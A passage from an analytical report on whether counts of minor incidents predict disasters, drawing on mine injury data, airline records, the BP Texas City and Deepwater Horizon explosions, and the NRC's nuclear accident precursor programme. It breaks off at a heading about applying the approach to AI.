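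| Incident in the previous year | Number, 2000–2012 | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, adjusted for hours worked and other incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

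Every type of incident predicted deaths before Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and for the other incident types. Much of that link came from exposure, since a mine with 1,000 workers will have more broken fingers and more deaths than a gravel pit with five. After the adjustment, a disabling injury raised the odds of a death by 37%, instead of multiplying them by more than six. The two middle categories, which made up 99% of the non-fatal injuries, no longer predicted deaths.

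In a simpler comparison, mines that went on to have a death had reported 3.6 lost-time injuries per 200,000 hours worked (roughly a year's work for 100 full-time workers), compared with 1.7 at other mines. The injury rate therefore had some predictive value, though it added little for someone who already knew the mine's size and its other incidents.

In the adjusted model, events without any injury predicted fatal accidents better than most injuries did, probably because of which events the law requires mines to report. These include fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, gas explosions, failures of hoisting equipment and unplanned roof falls. About three quarters of the 22,140 events were falls of rock from the roof or the working face. A rock that lands where a miner stood a minute earlier could have killed him much more easily than an accident that sprained his wrist.

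However, some of the association may only reflect that working underground is more dangerous. The adjusted model did not separate underground mines from sand and gravel pits, almost all of which are open to the sky and have no roof that could fall.

### Different categories, different triangles

Yorio and Moore also found that the result depended on how they defined severity. Under the regulator's categories, injuries that led to lost workdays had a smaller unadjusted effect than injuries that did not (1.10 against 1.19). If the triangle held, the more severe injuries would have the larger effect.

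The researchers then ignored the categories and added up all the days that each mine's workers had lost or spent on restricted duty. After adjusting for hours worked, mines with 1 to 16 such days in a year were no more likely to have a death the next year than mines with none. With 17 to 100 days, the odds were 1.75 times as high, and with more than 100 days they were 2.69 times as high. This looks much more like Heinrich's triangle, even though the mines and deaths are the same. But the researchers tried several ways of grouping the days before choosing these, which tends to make a pattern look cleaner than it is.

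The data also give no stable ratio for equating minor events with major ones. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 events without injury raised the risk of death as much as one disabling injury. They added the percentage increases, although the effects multiply in their model. Multiplying gives about 25 events, and using the adjusted odds ratios gives about 16. They also say that a fixed ratio is not realistic.

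They conclude that mines which reduce their minor incidents should expect fewer deaths, by an unknown proportion. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because they observed the mines without changing anything in them. Good managers may prevent both roof falls and deaths, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Reporting fewer roof falls without preventing any would not reduce deaths.

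### Fewer injuries, but not fewer deaths

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examined other American records, covering 17 years and more than three trillion hours of work, and found no discernible association between the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) and deaths. TRIR is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work. The injuries occurred almost entirely at random, and a company would need hundreds of millions of hours of work before its TRIR meant much. A hundred million hours is a year's work for about 50,000 people, so most companies are far too small.

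This conflicts with the mine study less than it appears to. TRIR counts a cut that needs stitches the same as an amputation, so it consists mainly of the kinds of injury that lost their predictive value in Yorio and Moore's adjusted model.

Trends over time are also hard to reconcile with a constant ratio. According to *Safety in the Boardroom*, the Construction Safety Research Alliance's guide for company directors, the rate of recordable injuries has declined across American industries while the fatality rate has barely changed for over a decade. Manuele found a similar pattern in insurance claims between 1999 and 2003, when claims worth less than $2,000 fell about three times as much as those between $10,000 and $50,000, and about five times as much as those above $50,000.

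One explanation is that deaths often have different causes from the more frequent injuries. Mendeloff and Gray (2020) report in *Measuring Workplace Risks across States* that in American construction, road crashes, other transport accidents and violence account for 25–30% of deaths but only about 5% of injuries with lost or restricted days. Teaching builders to lift properly will reduce back injuries but not road crashes. The research on causes is mixed, though. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found distinct causes for accidents of different severity, and another, on British railways, that found consistent causes across severity levels.

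The other explanation is a change in reporting. If employers have become better at discouraging small claims, minor injuries will appear to fall faster than deaths even if both have fallen at the same rate. We cannot tell from national trends alone which explanation is right, but comparisons between places offer some clues.

### States and countries that report few injuries

Mendeloff and Gray compared reported injury rates and death rates in construction across 24 American states from 1996 to 2014. They left out deaths from road crashes, public transport and violence, so that the remaining deaths had more to do with building sites. States with higher rates of reported injuries had lower death rates, with a correlation of −0.37. Georgia's employers reported half as many injuries per worker as Wisconsin's, but Georgia's death rate was 2.5 times Wisconsin's.

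If minor and fatal accidents had different causes, that could explain a correlation near zero, but not a negative one. Mendeloff and Gray suspect that employers who suppress injury reports also tend to care less about safety. Compensation rules also affect reporting. In states where injured workers must wait seven days for benefits, reported injury rates are 30–40% lower than in states where they wait three. With only 24 states, the correlation of −0.37 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was stronger in each half of the period (−0.45 and −0.44).

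Misreading these figures has had political consequences. When Congress considered a bill in 1999 that would have required firms to run safety programmes, opponents pointed out that California, Washington and Oregon already had such a requirement and reported more lost workdays than average. But all three states had death rates well below the average.

In *States with low non-fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice-versa*, Mendeloff and Burns (2013) had earlier found correlations between −0.30 and −0.70 between states' non-fatal injury rates and fatality rates in construction. The negative correlation was much weaker when they compared only fatal and non-fatal falls from heights, which suggests that mixing hazards causes part of the problem. But even for this single hazard, states with more injuries did not clearly have more deaths, presumably because employers still reported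 injuries at different rates.

Differences between countries are more extreme. Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship between Free Press and Under-Reporting of Non-Fatal Occupational Injuries*, compared official figures from 39 countries for 2015 and found no correlation between the death rate and the total injury rate. Kyrgyzstan reported about one death for every six injuries, while the United Kingdom reported about one for every 1,900. Accidents in Kyrgyzstan are unlikely to be 300 times as deadly. Countries with less press freedom had more deaths per reported injury, even after the researchers adjusted for income, health spending and type of work. The researchers think employers in these countries can hide injuries more easily, whereas deaths are hard to hide anywhere.

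Countries also collect these figures differently, some from insurers and others from labour inspectors, so press freedom may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the explanation, a low injury count is weak evidence about how many workers die.

### Airlines with more incidents had fewer deaths

Airlines seem to offer a cleaner test, since they keep detailed records and fatal crashes are widely reported. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang ran one in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They measured each airline's danger as the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. They calculated this by adding up the share of passengers killed in each crash and dividing the total by the number of flights. A crash that killed a fifth of its passengers, for example, added 0.2 to the total.

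They then correlated this death risk with the number of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures for the major US airlines between January 1990 and March 1996. They counted an event as an accident if it involved a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. They excluded turbulence, other minor accidents in flight and mishaps at the gate from serious accidents.

| Non-fatal events | Correlation with passenger death risk |
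| --- | --- |
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more non-fatal events had, if anything, a lower death risk. Barnett (1997) had presented the same correlations in a talk, *Up Where We Belong?*, where he pointed out that removing minor events from the count made it a worse guide to the risk of death, although one would expect it to become a better one. The industry's history also fits this pattern. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled on US domestic routes, while the death risk fell by two-thirds.

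Differences in reporting could explain some of the negative correlation. An airline whose pilots talk openly about mistakes may record more incidents and have fewer crashes, much like Edmondson's hospital units. But an airline can hardly conceal a badly damaged aircraft, so reporting should matter least for serious accidents, yet the correlation was most negative for those. Good emergency procedures could also contribute, because a skilled crew that gets everyone out of a burning plane turns what would have been a fatal accident into a non-fatal one.

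Chance may be the best explanation, because fatal crashes are rare. Between 1987 and 1996, the large established US carriers had 15 accidents with passenger deaths in 44.7 million domestic flights. USAir accounted for more than half of the weighted total, but Barnett and Wang calculate an 11% probability that one airline would have so large a share by chance. In the previous decade, USAir's death risk had been about a fifth of the other carriers'. If the death risks of individual airlines are mostly noise, nothing will correlate with them reliably. Even with ten airlines, a correlation would have to be above about 0.63 or below about -0.63 to be statistically significant.

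The airline data are therefore poor evidence that incidents are a sign of safety. But they show that a passenger in the 1990s could not have picked a safer airline by choosing one with few incidents. Barnett and Wang still want safety professionals to study every incident, since each may reveal how to prevent the next one.

### When a minor accident is a warning

Minor events are most useful for predicting deaths when they involve the same hazard, happen at the same site, and are reported consistently from year to year. Roof falls in a single mine nearly meet these conditions. The falling rock is dangerous whether or not it hits anyone, the roof and the miners stay much the same from year to year, and the law requires a report even if nobody gets hurt.

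Suppose a mine has 20 roof falls a year and one in 500 kills somebody, which means one death every 25 years on average. If the number of falls doubles to 40, the expected time between deaths drops to about 12 years. This change would take decades to show up in the death figures, but the mine's managers would see it in the roof falls within a year. This early warning is the main attraction of Heinrich's idea, and it doesn't require the ratio to hold anywhere else.

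The number of minor accidents tracks the risk of fatal ones only if the chance of a minor accident turning fatal stays the same. If a mine brings in remote-controlled machines and half as many people work near falling rock, the number of rockfalls could double without changing the risk of death.

The mine study does not quite test this situation, because it pooled thousands of mines and so largely compared them with one another. A better test would compare each mine with its own past, one hazard at a time. The 668 fatal years, spread over so many mines and hazards, may include too few deaths for such a test.

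Several safety researchers now want companies to classify accidents by the harm they could have caused instead of the harm they did cause. Manuele, who rejects the triangle, accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones if they involve a source of high energy, such as heavy vehicles or live electrical equipment. CSRA urges directors to focus on serious injuries and deaths instead of all injuries. On this view, a company should investigate a spanner that falls 30 metres and misses everyone, but need not investigate an ankle sprained in the car park, even if the sprain keeps someone off work for three weeks.

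The approach makes sense, and the mine data on disabling injuries and roof falls give it some support. But it relies on supervisors' judgement, as harm grades do in hospitals, so the count could rise just because a company has trained its supervisors to spot potentially serious events.

Even the best of this evidence mainly concerns accidents that kill one person at a time. Yorio and Moore recorded only whether a mine had a death in a given year, so an explosion that killed dozens of miners would count the same as a rock that killed one. Anticipating an explosion would require counting gas build-ups and ventilation failures, and a mine could have many of those in a year without any injuries.

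## Low injury rates before the Texas City and Deepwater Horizon explosions

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery's rate of recordable injuries had been about a third of the industry average, and in July 2004 its managers had told a visiting executive that the rate was the "best ever". The accident is now the standard example of why a company cannot judge its risk of an explosion by counting injuries.

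### An overfilled tower

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), workers were restarting part of the refinery that morning after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower without letting any out, contrary to the written procedure. The gauge could measure the level only in the bottom three metres or so, and it wrongly showed the level falling while the tower filled. A separate high-level alarm failed to go off.

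The liquid eventually overflowed into a pipe at the top of the tower and forced open three relief valves, which discharged it into a drum. The drum's open chimney had no flare to burn off escaping fuel. Liquid shot out of the chimney, evaporated as it fell and formed a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 37 metres from the drum.

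The same chimney had released flammable material eight times in earlier years. Three of these releases did not appear in any BP database, staff had recorded the other five as environmental releases, and only two of the eight led to a safety investigation. In more than three quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the readings, which the control computer had stored.

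The refinery as a whole was also leaking more often. Oil, gas or other material escaped from equipment at Texas City 399 times in 2002, 493 times in 2003 and 607 times in 2004, according to figures obtained by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, the former secretary of state James Baker.

Injury rates don't count leaks that hurt nobody, and even deaths hardly affect them. The standard American rate excludes deaths, and BP's version counted each death as one injury. Three people died at Texas City in 2004, which at a site with 1,800 employees would add less than 0.2 injuries per 100 workers to BP's rate.

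### Personal safety and process safety

Engineers distinguish *personal safety* from *process safety*. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means controlling dangerous materials and energy so that they do not cause a fire, an explosion or a toxic release.

A company can prevent many injuries with handrails, gloves and seat belts, but to prevent an explosion it has to inspect pipes, test alarms and replace outdated equipment. Dunlop's *Beyond the safety triangle* discusses research which found that, at chemical plants, most injuries causing lost work time came from transport collisions or activities such as walking around the site. A plant could eliminate all of those injuries and be just as likely to explode, contrary to what Heinrich's ratio implies.

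The year before the Texas City explosion, three BP process safety engineers warned in an article that traditional measures such as days away from work are a poor guide to process safety. The article drew lessons from three serious incidents in 2000 at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. One of the engineers was the process safety manager at Texas City.

BP's executives nevertheless used the injury rate to decide how worried to be. The company's vice president for health and safety in refining told the Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not because injury rates had improved. The Board concluded that the low rate had given BP a misleading picture of process safety. The Baker panel, which examined all five of BP's American refineries, found that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling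 the risk of explosions. It added that other companies did the same.

The federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), made a similar mistake. After an explosion killed 23 people at another Texas plant in 1989, OSHA noted that the petrochemical industry had fewer injuries than the rest of manufacturing. It proposed to consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing which sites to inspect. But the Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA continued to focus on workplaces with high injury rates. Between 1995 and the Texas City explosion, OSHA conducted no comprehensive planned inspections of oil refineries, although some states did.

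BP's executives used the injury rate to judge the risk of a major explosion, but it contained little information about that risk. A low rate was not a bad sign, either. The Baker panel thought that BP had improved personal safety, and plenty of refineries with few injuries have never had a major explosion.

### Seven years without a lost-time injury

BP had hired the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned and operated by Transocean, to drill a well in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and causing the largest accidental oil spill in history. According to Loud (2016), a safety consultant, the rig had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. Several executives from both companies were on board on the day of the explosion to congratulate the crew on its safety record.

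The danger on a drilling rig comes largely from oil and gas under high pressure, and the crew protects itself mainly by watching pressures and flows for signs that oil or gas is entering the well. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster described several such signs. Six weeks before the explosion, fluid from the surrounding rock flowed into the well, and the crew took about half an hour to notice. On the last evening, they tested the seal at the bottom of the well by lowering the pressure inside and checking whether it rose again. It rose repeatedly, but they accepted a mistaken explanation and decided that the well had passed. About three quarters of an hour before the explosion, the pressure in the drill pipe began to rise when it should have been falling.

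Errors such as the misread pressure test did not immediately injure anyone, so they did not affect the injury record. Transocean's injury statistics remained good even after the explosion. In its 2011 proxy statement, the company acknowledged the deaths but described 2010 as its best year for safety, based on its rate of recordable incidents and a measure of their potential severity. It paid its executives safety bonuses partly on that basis, and they donated the money to the victims' families after public criticism.

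### Bonuses and unreported injuries

At Texas City, too, bonuses depended partly on the injury rate. Cost targets determined half of the bonus and safety a tenth, and for 2003–04 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP raised the site's bonuses despite three deaths there in 2004. A few days before the explosion, the refinery's head thanked supervisors for safety efforts that had helped to "improve all of our payouts".

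Before 2003, the bonus formula had also included a measure of process safety, the share of follow-up tasks, such as those from accident investigations, that staff completed on time. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager linked the decline to the measure's removal from the formula. But the 95% may have been too high, because the Board also found that staff at Texas City often marked safety tasks as complete when nobody had done them properly.

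Bonuses can therefore make a figure less useful as a measure of safety in two ways. People may focus on whatever the company measures and neglect the rest, so the figure is accurate but less informative about safety as a whole. Or they may improve the figure without preventing any injuries. For example, Loud notes that a company can classify an injury as a first-aid case, count the injured person as a contractor, or intimidate employees into keeping quiet. Workers may also keep quiet voluntarily because they don't want to cost their colleagues a bonus.

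Two documents suggest that the Texas City refinery underreported incidents. After a pipe ruptured and caused a $30 million fire in 2004, BP's investigators wrote that the refinery's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes". A business plan dated eight days before the explosion said that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences", and listed this as a key risk. Nobody has established how much of the low injury rate was due to underreporting.

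In *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (2008), Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti measured the effect at 38 companies working on one large construction site in the north-western United States. A single insurance programme covered all the companies, so the researchers could compare its medical records with the injuries each company had entered in its official log. They also surveyed 1,390 workers about their company's *safety climate*, meaning how seriously employees think their employer takes safety.

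The companies logged 3.11 injuries per 100 workers a year and left out another 10.90 that they should have logged. Companies with a good safety climate omitted 47% of their injuries, and those with a poor one omitted 81%.

Suppose two contractors of the same size each have 100 injuries. At these rates, the one with the good climate would log 53 and the one with the poor climate 19. A client who hired the contractor with fewer recorded injuries would choose the wrong one. The contractor with the poor climate would need almost 280 injuries to log 53.

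The comparison covers one building site and does not isolate the effect of bonuses, since a poor safety climate can discourage reporting in many ways. But the overall gap is not unusual. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2016) cites a government audit suggesting that American employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing incentives.

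### Counting leaks and failed barriers

The Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (the oil industry's trade association) and the steelworkers' union to develop a standard set of process safety measures. The institute published its measures in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754, which sorts events and conditions into four tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Example from Texas City |
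| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Large releases of material, or releases with serious consequences such as a death | The explosion |
| 2 | Smaller releases with lesser consequences | Possibly some of the eight earlier releases from the chimney, depending on their size |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as equipment running outside its safe limits | Startups in which the tower filled too high |
| 4 | Weaknesses in maintenance and management, such as overdue inspections | The faulty gauge that nobody repaired before the startup |

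Companies are supposed to publish their Tier 1 and Tier 2 events and use the other two tiers internally. Fixed thresholds limit arguments about which events belong in the top two tiers. For example, if 500 kilograms of flammable gas escape outdoors within an hour, the release belongs in Tier 1 even if it injures nobody, though somebody still has to notice the leak and estimate how much escaped.

Companies calculate the published rates by dividing the number of Tier 1 or Tier 2 events by hours worked, as they do for injuries. That makes sense for falls, because more workers means more people who can fall, but leaks depend more on the amount and condition of the equipment. If a refinery automates a control room and halves its staff, its rate will double even if the number of leaks stays the same.

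Tier 4 measures are easy to produce but hard to compare. The Baker panel collected figures on overdue inspections from BP's five American refineries and found that the refineries had counted different things. At the end of 2005, the Toledo refinery reported 1,803 overdue checks of individual points on its pipes, while the Carson refinery reported 363 overdue piping systems, each of which contained many such points. The Cherry Point refinery had reported almost no overdue inspections for years, but the panel's consultants found several vessels and numerous pipes there that were overdue for inspection.

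The tiers form a pyramid much like Heinrich's, and a rise in the lower tiers is meant to warn of a disaster at the top. There is little direct evidence that it does. The mine study offers some indirect support, since roof falls and other dangerous events that injured no one predicted deaths better than most injuries did. But a single refinery has too few Tier 1 events to show a pattern, and pooling refineries again means comparing sites that report differently.

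Reported leaks at Texas City rose by 52% in the two years before the explosion, which fits the theory, but part of the increase could have come from better reporting. Toledo fits less well. In 2005 it reported 99 leaks, more than five times as many as Carson, which had the next highest number among BP's other American refineries. Toledo did have a fatal fire, but not until 2022, so the 2005 count would have been of little use as a warning 17 years in advance.

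### Warning signs in hindsight

Dunlop reports the safety researcher Andrew Hale's argument that investigations of major accidents always find warning signs. That may be true, but investigators mostly study places where something has gone badly wrong. The Board reviewed 30,000 documents, and a search that large would probably turn up alarming memos at many refineries that never exploded. We would need to know how common such signs were elsewhere to tell whether the ones at Texas City could have predicted the accident.

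Some evidence suggests that warning signs were common at BP. In early 2004, the company's internal auditors reviewed safety audits of 35 of its businesses and found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 of them. An executive who treated such problems as a sign of imminent disaster would have raised many false alarms.

Not every measure at Texas City got worse before the explosion. The number of leaks rose, but the Baker panel's figures show that overdue inspections fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004, despite a slight rise in the final year. If the refinery had never exploded, a consultant could have cited this drop as a success, but it is easy to overlook in hindsight.

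Some people at BP wrote down their fears before the Texas City explosion, so the danger was not apparent only in hindsight. A 2002 study found "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident", citing more than 80 releases of oil and gas in two years. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed the workforce reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The following month, the refinery's health and safety manager wrote in an email, "we are on the verge of something bigger happening".

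The most quoted warning came from a business plan the week before the explosion, which said that the Texas City refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Anyone who knew the site's history could have made the same prediction, because 23 people had died there in the previous 30 years, an average of one every 16 months. The consultants' finding is more persuasive because they could compare the refinery with other organisations they had worked with. They told its managers that they had never seen such intense worry about catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment.

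There was also a stronger reason for concern about the tower than any trend: whenever the liquid rose above the gauge's range during a startup, operators lost track of how full the tower was, which was one of the steps that led to the explosion. An engineer could have worked out what else had to go wrong, and roughly how likely that was, without waiting to see whether such startups correlated with disasters at other refineries. But someone would have had to think of the accident first. BP's teams had analysed the unit's hazards several times, as the law required, but according to the Chemical Safety Board they had never identified the possibility that an overfilled tower could send liquid out of the chimney.

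## How the US nuclear regulator estimates meltdown risk from incidents

When equipment fails or an operator makes a mistake at an American nuclear power plant, analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) routinely work out what else would have had to go wrong to damage the reactor's core, and how likely that was. Core damage means the nuclear fuel overheats and begins to break up or melt. Nobody made a similar calculation for the Texas City tower. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme is probably the most developed attempt in any industry to estimate the risk of a disaster from incidents that stopped short of one.

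In 1978, an expert committee recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse partial accidents as they occurred, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The next year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the NRC responded by setting up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The programme still publishes results every year, most recently in the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

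### From an event report to a probability

Federal rules require the companies that run reactors to report certain events, such as the failure of a safety system. They filed 138 reports in 2023 (Hunter, 2024, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report*) and 165 in 2024 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Reviewers check each report against a list of criteria and discard most of the reports. In 2024 they discarded 141 and passed the other 24 to analysts.

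The analysts then place the event in a model of that plant. The model starts from a disturbance, such as a burst pipe or a lost power line, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Some branches end in a safe shutdown and others in core damage. Each branch has a probability, which for a pump or generator depends on how often such equipment fails.

To score an event, the analysts mark whatever failed as failed and recalculate the chance of core damage. The result is called the *conditional core damage probability*. Systems that worked during the event keep their usual chance of failure in the calculation, so the plant doesn't get a better score because they happened to work that day.

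Suppose a storm cuts off a reactor's outside power. The plant has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If neither starts, the crew fails to restore power in time on one occasion in ten. The chance of core damage is then 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in 100,000. If one generator happens to be in pieces for maintenance when the storm arrives, the chance is one in 1,000. In both cases the lights come back on and nobody gets hurt, and an ordinary incident count would go up by one. (Real analysts also allow for a shared cause, such as bad fuel, that stops both generators, which would raise the first figure.)

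Some faults are found without a storm. If a generator fails a test and turns out to have been broken for three months, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over those months. They count at most one year of any fault, even if it lasted longer.

An event generally becomes a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets two higher thresholds, one in 10,000 for "important" precursors and one in 1,000 for "significant" ones. For events that shut a reactor down, the minimum score to be a precursor can be higher and varies by plant. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored six in a million and was not a precursor, because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at the South Texas plant that July was a precursor even though it scored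 lower, at four in a million.

The NRC identified ten precursors in 2024. Two of them came from the same broken generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, because the generator served two reactors and the NRC counted the failure once for each. Even the NRC's count therefore depends partly on how it records failures.

Finally, the analysts add up the scores and divide by the number of reactor-years, the combined time that all the country's reactors operated. This gives an index of risk per reactor per year.

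### Two events out of 74

An invented year with 100 reactors shows how differently the index and a count behave.

| Event | Number | Chance of core damage, each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator fails a test | 40 | 2 in a million | 80 in a million |
| Outside power lost, all backups available | 5 | 20 in a million | 100 in a million |
| Outside power lost, one generator under repair | 1 | 2,000 in a million | 2,000 in a million |
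| All events | 46 | | 2,180 in a million |

Dividing by 100 reactor-years gives an index of about 22 in a million. If the next year is the same but without the worst event, the count falls from 46 to 45 and the index falls by more than 90%.

Real scores are almost as uneven. From 2015 to 2024 the NRC found 74 precursors, and Hunter calculates that two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk. Each of the two carried as much risk as 67 average precursors from the rest of the list. The South Texas plant had only one precursor on record before 2024 and then had three in a year, but the three had a combined score below 20 in a million.

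The drawback is that a single event can change the index sharply from one year to the next. *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, by the NRC's then executive director (Travers, 1998), gives an index of 24 in a million for 1996 and 0.6 in a million for 1997. Most of the 1996 figure comes from the Catawba plant in South Carolina, which lost outside power that February while a generator was out for maintenance. The event scored two in 1,000, which is about 20 in a million when averaged over the roughly 100 reactors in operation. Nothing comparable happened in 1997, so the index fell sharply without American reactors becoming 39 times safer.

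Hunter takes the lack of a rising trend over the past decade as a sign that the industry manages its risks well, but the data are too sparse to support much confidence in that. One more event like the two worst would have raised the ten-year total by about a third. Because the total depends so heavily on two precursors, the number of precursors per year is a poor guide to it.

### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

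According to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the Davis-Besse plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio, shut down on 16 February 2002 to refuel and to inspect the nozzles in the lid of its reactor vessel. A cracked nozzle came loose while workers were repairing it. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack, probably for six to eight years, and had eaten away the steel around the nozzle. The lid's carbon steel was 165 mm thick, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The leak had eaten all the way through it in an area about the size of a palm, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the water.

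The plant's staff discovered two more problems that year. After a pipe break, the escaped water collects in a sump and pumps are supposed to send it back to the core, but loose paint and other debris could have clogged the sump. The high-pressure pumps would also probably have failed if debris had reached them.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the resulting increase in the probability of core damage at six in 1,000 over the year before the discovery. Most of this came from one sequence of failures. The analysts estimated a 3% chance that the lid would have given way and left a large hole, a 20% chance that the sump would then have clogged, and an 80% chance that the operators could not then have kept the core cool. Multiplying these gives about 0.5%, close to the published figure of 0.44% for this sequence.

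They also ran the calculation for each fault on its own.

| Fault | Increase in the chance of core damage over a year |
| --- | --- |
| Corroded lid only | 600 in a million |
| Debris in the sump only | 1 in a million |
| Vulnerable pumps only | 3 in a million |
| All three together | 6,000 in a million |

The separate figures add up to about 600 in a million, a tenth of the true combined figure. The clogged sump mattered a great deal with a corroded lid but hardly at all with a sound one, because a plant with a sound lid would almost certainly never have needed the sump. A database that gave each fault its own entry, even with a careful severity score, would have missed the added risk from having both faults at once.

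The analysis also gives an estimate "comparable to the decision to operate", meaning the decision to let the reactor keep running before the shutdown. This estimate covers six weeks and only one danger, that a cracked nozzle might shoot out of the lid. It is six in a million, a thousand times lower than the final one. The shorter period explains a factor of about eight. The remaining factor of more than 100 comes from the hole and the problems with the sump and pumps, which nobody had reported yet.

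Compulsory reporting cannot reveal a fault that nobody has noticed. Of the 99 precursors between 2008 and 2017 that involved faulty equipment or design rather than a sudden disturbance, 24 had existed for at least ten years, including ten that dated from the plant's construction, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018). The NRC adds such faults to the index for every full year they existed, so the figures for recent years can still rise as inspectors find old faults.

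Core damage is also not yet a catastrophe in this report's sense, because a thick containment building surrounds the reactor. NIRS (2002), an American group that campaigns against nuclear power, quoted an assessment that core damage at Davis-Besse would have a 0.15% chance of causing a large early release of radioactivity. Multiplying this by the six in 1,000 chance of core damage gives about one in 100,000. That is probably too low, since a clogged sump would also have disabled the sprays that remove heat and radioactive iodine from the air inside the building.

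### How far to trust the scores

Each score depends on a risk model, and some of the inputs have been badly wrong. In 1975 a major study put the chance of a clogged sump at one in a million, with hardly any explanation. From 1989 the usual figure was 50 in a million. After new research, the NRC's analysts estimated that a large break in the lid at Davis-Besse would have had a 1–10% chance of clogging the sump even without the extra debris, at least 200 times the 1989 figure.

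Even with the old, mistaken figure for the sump, the analysts would have estimated two in 1,000 for Davis-Besse, because the core could have overheated in other ways. The assumptions they considered realistic gave estimates from about two to 30 in 1,000, all high enough to make the event a significant precursor.

Less extreme events can move between categories. When the Byron plant in Illinois lost outside power in 2012, the NRC's first estimate was seven in a million. A revision raised it to 40 in a million, and the full precursor analysis raised it to 100 in a million, mostly because of its assumptions about operators' errors. For a similar event at Catawba the same year, the estimate fell from 100 to nine in a million. The NRC makes its first estimates quickly to help decide whether to send inspectors, so some revision is normal. Still, it seems wise to read a score as an order of magnitude.

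The risk estimate also leaves out any path to a meltdown that is not in the model. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. If analysts had used a model without floods of that size to score an earlier generator fault there, they would have given it a low score because they would have counted on the other generators to work. The NRC added earthquakes to all its plant models by the end of 2017 and high winds by 2020, but in 2024 most of the models still did not include fires or floods that start inside the plant. When a hazard is missing from the model, the analyst makes a rough judgement from other studies.

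The NRC's best reply is that incidents reveal what the models leave out. Travers reported that about 15% of the precursors from 1994 to 1996 involved something not specifically included in the plants' own risk studies, as did three of the five in 1997. Once an incident has exposed part of a missing accident path, engineers can add that path to the model, but a path that has never begun to unfold can stay out indefinitely.

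Adding up the scores also double counts some of the risk. Suppose reactors lose outside power 100 times, the backup generators fail on one of those occasions, and the core is damaged one time in 100 when both are gone. The expected number of meltdowns is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01. In the 99 cases where the generators worked, the analysts still assume the usual 1 in 100 chance of failure, so each case scores 0.0001 and all 99 add up to about 0.01. The one case where the generators did fail scores another 0.01. The total is about 0.02, twice what it should be, because the analysts have counted both the possibility of a generator failure and the failure itself.

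The NRC once compared the index with the meltdown rates predicted by the plants' risk studies, and the two roughly agreed. It has since dropped these comparisons as inappropriate and uses the index mainly to look for trends. If the double counting inflates every year's index by a similar factor, it barely affects the trend. Changes in method are a bigger problem. Travers thought better modelling might have contributed to the low number of precursors in 1997, and the NRC decided not to recalculate the earlier ones.

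The accident record is too short to show whether the scores are right. The index averaged 13 in a million from 1992 to 1997. For 100 reactors, that would mean core damage about once every 770 years. If the real rate were ten times as high, the United States would still have had a better than even chance of going 45 years without core damage.

### What it would take to do this for AI

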